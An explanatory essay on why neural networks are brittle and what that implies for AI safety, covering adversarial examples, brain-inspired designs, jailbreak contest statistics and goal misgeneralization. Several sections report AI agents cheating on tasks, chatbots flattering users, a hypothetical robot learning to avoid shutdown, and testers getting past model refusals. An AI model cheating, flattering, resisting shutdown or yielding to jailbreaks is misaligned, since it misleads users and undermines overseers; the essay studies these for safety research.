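Sparse activity might help because a small change to the input has no effect on neurons that stay silent. In 2019 Chang Xiao and colleagues built networks that keep only the strongest responses in each layer and set the rest to zero. The output jumps whenever the set of strongest responses changes, and they intended these jumps to obstruct gradient attacks. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues reduced the network's accuracy almost to zero by estimating the gradient from many nearby points. Their result doesn't rule out other forms of sparse coding. FlyNet doesn't settle the question either, because it has sparse wiring, which is different from sparse activity.

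The genome's small size might also help. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that an error which survives compression into a genome probably reflects something basic about the task rather than an accident of training. A similar bottleneck might therefore remove blind spots specific to one set of weights, but it would be less likely to remove the fragile but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, since those come from the data.

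Researchers can imitate the bottleneck by having a small network generate the weights of a large one:

$$w_{ij}=g(c_i,c_j)$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* and *c<sub>j</sub>* are short codes for two neurons, and *g* is the small network that sets the strength of their connection. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights. Ten-bit codes are enough to label the neurons, and a *g* with 20 inputs and 30 hidden units has only 661 parameters. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks generated this way performed as well as directly trained ones and had far more compressible weights, but it mentions robustness only as a potential benefit.

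Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, want AI to imitate the whole process of development. They point out that a genome encodes what cells do, not the shape of the finished body. A limb starts with only the precursors of bone and skin, and other tissues form around them in response to their signals. A mutation that changes the bones therefore doesn't need matching mutations for muscles and nerves. This explains well how a body tolerates changes to its own parts, and the artificial tissue that Hampton and Adami grew back is a small example. The argument gives less reason to expect resistance to misleading pictures. FlyNet copies wiring that a genome produced, yet it was the least robust to attacks of the three networks of its kind.

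### Brain-like networks and robust ones

If something about brains, such as their architecture, makes them robust, networks that resemble brains more closely should be harder to fool. Hoak and colleagues tested this with 144 vision models and 105 benchmarks, which measure how closely a model matches brain recordings or human behaviour, or how well it performs on altered pictures. The abstract of an earlier version, from 2025, gives 114 models.

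Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 9% of the variation in robust accuracy, and average similarity to human behaviour explained at most 6%. Both figures come from the weakest attack, with *ε* = 0.25/255. At 1/255, which is only a quarter of the usual limit on ImageNet, they fell to 3% and 0%, and neither was statistically significant.

Some individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with robustness, especially those that measure responses to texture in an early visual area or whether a model relies on shape more than texture. But Hoak and colleagues calculated 315 correlations, of which about 16 would pass the usual significance test by chance. Some of the models had also undergone adversarial training, which can change both a model's robustness and what it relies on.

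Other studies also find that networks can become harder to fool without becoming more like human or monkey vision. Feng, Linsley and colleagues, in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, report that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, fooling them took larger changes to the image, but those changes had less to do with the parts of a picture that people use. Training networks to rely on the same parts as people improved both robustness and this match with people, without lowering accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that adversarial training didn't bring networks' decisions closer to those decoded from monkeys' brains. McNeal and Ratan Murty, whose adversarially trained networks did look more brain-like, stress that brains may become robust in a different way.

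### Training on recordings from brains

Researchers can also make a network more brain-like directly. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) describes a network that learned to classify pictures while also matching recordings from mice. Its training objective was roughly

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{i,j}\big(S^{\text{network}}_{ij}-S^{\text{brain}}_{ij}\big)^2$$

where *S<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity between the responses to pictures *i* and *j*, and *α* sets how much the match counts. The network became more robust, but by one measure it scored 0.0034, compared with 0.029 for the best defence of the time. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) later replaced the mouse data with similarities calculated from the pictures' own pixels and obtained the same improvement, so the mice may not have been necessary.

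The best evidence that brain data can improve robustness comes from networks trained to match human brain activity. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe networks that each learned to match one of seven areas along the pathway for recognizing objects. Networks that matched later areas were more robust than those that matched earlier ones. Matching random signals, or responses to the wrong pictures, gave no such improvement.

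Shuffling the responses also destroys information about which pictures look alike, so this control alone can't rule out the pixel explanation. The steady improvement from earlier to later areas is harder to explain that way, since later areas depend less on the exact pixels.

Shao and colleagues then looked for the cause. Networks that relied more on a middle range of detail, which is important for human recognition, were more robust, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks. But training other networks directly to rely on that range didn't improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Training networks to rely on coarse detail helped only modestly. Since even an almost perfect correlation didn't identify the cause, there is good reason to be careful with the much weaker correlations between brain-likeness and robustness.

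### How much architecture explains when training is the same

The networks that learned from human brain data had the same basic architecture as the ones they outperformed, so their robustness is evidence that the gap comes from training. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) similarly compares versions of one transformer design trained in several ways. The training method changed both how brain-like the network was and how well it withstood attacks.

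Training clearly matters more than architecture for robustness to small targeted changes. On CIFAR-10, even Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2017 had about four times the robust accuracy of the multi-resolution design without adversarial training. Among the best adversarially trained networks, a transformer and a convolutional network differ by little more than one percentage point. Architecture matters more for ordinary disturbances and damage. Extra video frames removed most of the errors caused by noise without any training on noise, and the residual stream probably helps language models keep working after losing a layer.

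These comparisons may still underestimate the effect of architecture, because most of them add one feature at a time to a network with ordinary training. A brain-like network can still learn the fragile patterns that such training rewards. Noise, feedback and a fixed early stage might contribute more in combination, or when training already penalizes these patterns. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported higher robustness when they combined their design with adversarial training, but Zhang and colleagues could not check this because neither those networks nor their training code was public.

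## What each explanation implies for AI safety

The three explanations imply different priorities for safety work. If networks are brittle because of how developers train them, the remedy is better training. If the cause is a lack of bodies or the wrong architecture, the same money would do more good in robotics or in the search for new designs. Some risks stay the same whichever explanation is right, and the worst come from systems that are robust in harmful ways.

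### If training is the cause

The optimization explanation predicts that the gap will close. In one of its two versions, the amount of training matters most, so models should become harder to fool as they become more capable, even if nobody works specifically on robustness. Researchers can test this in language models with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer has tried to block. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports results from a public contest that the UK government's AI Security Institute helped run. Models that did better on a test of hard science questions were slightly harder to jailbreak, but their scores explained only about 10% of the variation.

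Targeted work made a much larger difference. The institute's testers took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, in one model and over seven hours in another released six months later. Davies credits such gains to extra training for robustness and to separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges. Two models are a small sample, and the testers broke the first with an attack that was already public. Still, the result fits the second version of the explanation, in which the kind of training matters more than the amount, although adding a classifier also changes the design.

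The second version favours adversarial training against varied opponents, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model so that its developers can fix the flaws. Lehman and colleagues consider such methods useful but still examples of the anticipate-and-train approach. They also warn that training hard against a list of known risks can make a system more fragile to everything else, because it rewards the system for behaving as if the list were complete. Their example is the mortgage crisis of 2007, which they blame partly on models that assumed large numbers of risky loans could not default together.

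Proponents of this explanation want safety researchers to stop trying to foresee every change and instead train models to notice when a situation is new and adapt to it. Repeatedly practising thousands of anticipated tasks teaches a model those tasks, but it might learn to handle surprise if it kept meeting new ones. A developer could approximate this by scoring a model only on its first attempt at each kind of task and never using that kind again, though someone would have to keep inventing new kinds.

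Lehman and colleagues see a related problem in training chatbots on human preferences. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well with it. The reward model may fail to recognize an excellent but unusual answer because its training included nothing similar. The opposite error is worse for safety, since hard training can also find bad answers that the reward model rates highly. More optimization therefore helps only if the reward model is also robust.

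The optimization explanation would be doubtful if harder training stopped increasing the compute needed for a successful attack. In the Go experiments, successful new attackers still took little compute to train after nine rounds. If they took no more compute after hundreds of rounds against many kinds of opponent, training would seem to be the wrong remedy.

### If the lack of a body is the cause

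The body explanation predicts that systems trained only on text and images will stay brittle, while robots will become more robust than they are. Recent results don't fit this prediction well. Models without bodies now learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, while robot models still fail when someone moves the camera. A defender could reply that developers also train the newest language models by letting them act in software and see the results. But if acting in software counts as having a body, the explanation is about training data, which makes it a version of the optimization explanation.

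A body also seems unlikely to protect an AI against jailbreaks, which work through language. Fraudsters use language too, and they still persuade people, who have bodies, to hand over their savings.

Safety work based on this explanation includes training AI in realistic simulated bodies and building robots that maintain their own internal state. The second idea has a serious drawback. A machine rewarded for staying in good condition would register harm from any cause, including a person trying to switch it off. Engineers could leave shutdown out of the reward, but they would still have to make sure the machine didn't learn to avoid it for other reasons, such as being unable to recharge while off.

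The clearest evidence against this explanation would be a tie between drivers and passengers in the proposed version of the kitten experiment.

### If architecture is the cause

If the architecture explanation is right, making current designs larger should bring smaller and smaller gains until the designs change. One test is to compare designs by *E*, the constant in the scaling formula for adversarially trained image classifiers that represents the loss more data and parameters can't remove. It would be good evidence for the explanation if a very different design had a clearly lower *E* under the same training, and evidence against it if many different designs had about the same *E*.

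Lehman and colleagues suggest that researchers may have missed better designs because they have mostly explored the ones that are easy to train and run. The leading networks mostly lack the brain's feedback connections, which make training unstable and run slowly on current chips. Their argument is a reason to try other designs, but it isn't evidence that those designs would be more robust.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, sets out the broadest research programme of this kind. It starts from the observation that humans are the only known general intelligence and can cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore fairly safely and cooperate. It proposes to copy how the brain represents what the senses detect, build detailed simulations of brains and bodies, and train AI systems on brain recordings. It also proposes to work out the brain's learning objectives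 and to use neuroscience methods to interpret artificial networks.

Only part of this programme depends on the architecture explanation. Using brain recordings changes a network's training rather than its architecture, and better interpretation would be useful whichever explanation is right. So far, networks that matched later visual areas became more robust, but copying a fly's wiring didn't help. One risk is that a system imitating human brains closely enough might lie and seek power, as people do. Another is that a more robust design would probably also be more capable, while some of the tools researchers have built to inspect and test transformers would no longer work on it.

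### Failures that evolution can afford

Evolution preserves lineages by selecting among individuals, many of which die. A zebra mussel can lose nearly all of her eggs and still reproduce successfully. Nobody would accept the same process for software that controls a power grid, where it would mean releasing a thousand versions and keeping the ones that caused no blackout. Lehman and colleagues define robustness to the unforeseen as succeeding "or at least fail[ing] gracefully", and failing gracefully may matter more for a deployed system. For example, a self-driving car that stops safely in strange weather fails at its task but hurts no one.

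Developers can do some filtering before a full release, for example by giving a new model to a few users first. This catches common failures but usually misses rare ones. Suppose a model fails disastrously in one conversation in ten million. A trial of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and the first billion conversations after release would include about 100 disasters. Filtering also requires that people notice the failure and survive it.

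### Copies that share every weakness

In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the corn crop in the United States. Farmers had planted many hybrids, but most carried the same inherited trait, which made seed cheaper to produce but left the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. Copies of an AI model are even more alike than those hybrids were.

The danger lies in the spread of outcomes, since the average stays the same. If each of *n* copies fails with probability *q*, and any two copies' failures have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is

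$$\operatorname{Var}=n\,q(1-q)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

If 1,000 copies of an AI system each have a 1% chance of failing in a given week, an average of 10 fail per week. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3. If they always fail together, most weeks have no failures, but about once every two years all 1,000 fail at once. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the copies' failures raises the standard deviation to about 32. A hospital can plan for ten failures a week much more easily than for a rare week in which every copy fails.

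A new version of a model can inherit weaknesses too. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that low-skill attacks on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98–100% of the time in every high-risk area it tested. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked on it unchanged. Similarly, if one copy of a model checks another copy's work, an input that misleads one may mislead both. A checker from a different developer is probably safer, though attacks often transfer between networks trained on similar data.

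A developer can fix all identical copies of a model at once, which is a large advantage over a varied population. Quolls needed several generations of deaths before toad-avoiding animals became common. This advantage disappears when people can download a model's parameters, because the old copies stay in use and their owners can remove the safeguards. Davies reports that downloadable models were about 15 times easier to break than models that companies keep on their own servers.

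### Attempts that cost little to repeat

An attacker can succeed even if most attempts fail, just as a species can succeed even if most of its members fail. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 700 attempts and a 99.995% chance in 10,000.

Actual success rates are often higher than one in a thousand. In a public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models' safeguards, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The table gives results for three other models released that month. The first two columns show the chance that a single attempt to get help with a weapon succeeds, and the last shows how often the model cheated on ordinary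 tasks it carried out as an agent.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

However, attempts are far from independent. The contestants made about 1,260 attempts each on average. If everyone had made that many, with a 2.8% chance each time, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once, but only 26% did. Many probably gave up early, and skill must have varied a great deal, since those who succeeded did so 133 times on average. Requests can also vary in how often they succeed. Suppose a model always refuses 99% of harmful requests and complies with the rest 10% of the time. Its average failure rate is one in a thousand, yet 10,000 attempts at each request would succeed on only 1% of them. So a model with a low average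 failure rate may be one that anyone can break with enough attempts, or one that fails only on a few requests, and these need different fixes.

Attackers can also choose among models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The July 2026 estimates were $58 for Grok 4.5, where the jailbreak worked in every area tested, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000. An attacker who only wants an answer will use the model that is cheapest to jailbreak, so the strongest safeguards protect the public only from misuse that more easily jailbroken models can't support.

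With enough effort, people can get past the safeguards of even the better models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, describes a covert test by the US Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused its investigators at first, but in under 12 hours with each, the investigators obtained information that the office judged viable for planning an attack.

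Retrying is less dangerous if failed attempts have consequences. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the company notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and bans the attacker. Then

$$P(\text{success before a ban})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

With *p* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.01, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time, compared with near certainty when nobody is watching. Raising *d* to 0.1 lowers the success rate to 1%. But a determined attacker can open new accounts, and nobody can watch a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

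Several layers of defence also help, much as overlapping parts help a cell, but they can hide damage, as backup genes do in yeast. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of requests about evading safety screening in biology. With the full set of safeguards, the model refused every time. When the testers used an early version with the outer classifiers switched off, the model itself rarely refused, unlike earlier models. Testing only the finished product would have missed this problem. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request on its own.

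### Skills that outlast the goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something its developers didn't intend. In 2021 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin in a simple video game. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the program still jumped over the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the far right.

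A skilled system with the wrong goal can do worse than a broken one. In 2022 Rohin Shah and colleagues described a program that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program followed the partner and kept collecting penalties, so it scored worse than it would have if it had been unable to move.

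The mayfly that lays her eggs on asphalt has the same problem. She flies, mates and finds polarized light well, and if her wings had been damaged, she would not have reached the road.

Current AI agents sometimes cheat in a way that looks similar, getting a task marked as complete without doing it properly. Gray Swan measured cheating in 0.8% to 18.6% of runs, depending on the model, among the four newest models on the tracker. These rates don't show whether an agent has a lasting aim, such as passing tests, or only took a shortcut that time. In either case, making the agent more capable would not by itself stop the cheating and could make it harder to detect.

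None of these explanations of brittleness is therefore a complete guide to safety, because harder training, a body or a better design could each make a system pursue the wrong goal more reliably. In Langosco and colleagues' game, placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this failure much rarer. This worked because the researchers knew which two goals the program might be confusing.

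### The argument from evolved proxies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods, argue that training AI this way normally gives it the wrong goals. Their main evidence is evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives the example of squirrels, which store nuts because of an evolved urge, not because they know winter is coming. Their ancestors had to survive the winter before any of them could understand it, so selection favoured the urge. In humans, selection similarly favoured a taste for sugar over a concern for nutrition, because a link from the tongue to the brain's existing reward system was much easier to evolve than a concept of health.

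An evolved urge, such as the desire for sweet food, is a proxy for reproductive success because the two were correlated in the environment where the urge evolved. The link breaks when a species becomes clever enough to satisfy the urge directly. People can now make food that is sweeter than any fruit and bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient training likewise strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour, whether or not it matches what developers want. They cite chatbots that flatter their users. They think models have learned to get people to say they were helped, which training data often doesn't separate from helping them. In their view, a superintelligence with many such drives would pursue them by means its makers never considered, and human extinction would be a side effect.

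Critics reply that evolution is a poor guide to gradient training. Quintin Pope objects that almost nothing an animal learns passes to its offspring. A critic in the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* argues that a mutation can change how a brain grows and so set off an enormously long chain of computation, without making the search any harder. Gradient training has to calculate the effect of every change, so it tends to find short computations that the data directly support. The critic therefore thinks that looking for hidden planners with their own goals inside networks is mostly misguided, and that the brain would be a better analogy than evolution. The critic's objection has weakened since models began to reason at length before answering, because that lets them carry out long chains of computation.

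A defender in the same discussion lists facts that fit the analogy. For example, bacteria that have evolved resistance to antibiotics usually lose out to ordinary bacteria when there are no antibiotics, much as adversarially trained networks are less accurate than standard networks on ordinary pictures. The critic answers that parallels are easy to find afterwards, and that a useful analogy should predict something new.

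A bigger difference is probably that a language model learns from text what health, honesty and helpfulness are before developers begin to reward its behaviour. Training can therefore build on those concepts, whereas the squirrel's ancestors had no concept of winter and needed a crude urge instead. Developers can also look for bad motives and retrain the model, while selection acted only on results. But the flattering chatbots had learned the same concepts, and training still made them flatter people because people rewarded flattery.

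One example is enough to prove that selecting hard for an outcome can produce minds that want something else, and evolution provides it. Evolution can't show how often gradient training will do the same, or how far the resulting goals will stray, because the two processes differ in the respects that determine both. Experiments on trained models are better evidence on those questions than examples from evolution.

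### When brittleness limits harm

If a system has the wrong goal or the wrong user, its failures can protect people. Suppose a harmful project takes 100 steps and nothing corrects the errors. If the system completes each step 95% of the time, the project succeeds only about 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Greater reliability helps useful projects just as much, so developers work to remove this kind of brittleness.

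A known weakness could also serve as a last defence. Amateurs who learned the right trick could beat Go programs far stronger than any human. In principle, people could stop a dangerous system in a similar way, but they would have to find a weakness first and hope the system hadn't removed it.

Brittleness improves safety only when the part that fails is the part that would do harm. The worst combination for misuse is brittle safeguards with robust skills, and tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggest that some released models are close to it. In a system that controls a car or a power station, a breakdown may itself cause serious harm. Brittleness also gives little protection when failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. If someone can try a plan a thousand times without being caught, it is likely to succeed at least once even if it works only one time in a hundred.

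### Adversarial examples as a small alignment problem

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Stanislav Fort, a coauthor, had argued in 2024 that the two problems have the same form. People can't write down how they recognize a cat or what they value, so developers have to convey both through examples. The system's outputs then match human judgment in nearly every ordinary case, but it fails badly on some inputs that are too rare to turn up by chance yet easy to find by searching. Adversarial training and patching jailbreaks both remove such errors a few at a time. If researchers can't solve the problem when the task is sorting small pictures into ten classes, Fort sees little reason to expect success with human values.

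Salvatore and colleagues give a geometric version of the argument. Their image networks confidently accept vast numbers of pictures that mean nothing to people. The researchers expect a similar problem in language models, where enormous numbers of nonsense texts would lead the model to assign a high probability to a given next word. If so, good behaviour may be even harder to achieve across all possible texts than across all possible pictures.

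The comparison works best for jailbreaks, where an attacker searches for bad inputs. It can also apply to training on human preferences, where the chatbot does the searching and no outside attacker is needed. The training pushes the chatbot towards any answer that the reward model overrates, much as a gradient attack pushes a picture towards the wrong label.

The comparison works less well for wrong goals. The game-playing program could have had perfect vision and still run past the coin. The image problem also leaves out some of what makes AI safety hard, because nearly everyone agrees that the altered panda is still a panda, whereas people disagree about what an AI system should do in many difficult cases.

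In other respects alignment may be easier. A classifier in these tests has to label every picture, but an assistant can decline, ask a question or hand the decision to a person. Perfect robustness may also be unnecessary, since people manage without it. Fort doubts that small changes could ever fool people as they fool networks, but experiments with adversarially trained networks have changed what people report seeing, and anyone can be manipulated by other means. Most people are still safe enough to live beside, partly because laws and other people limit the damage one person's mistake can do.

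If adversarial examples are a good warm-up problem, methods that make image classifiers harder to fool should also make language models harder to jailbreak. Training on attacks has carried over to language models to some extent. But Davies also credits classifiers placed around the model, which can improve safety even if the model itself remains easy to fool.
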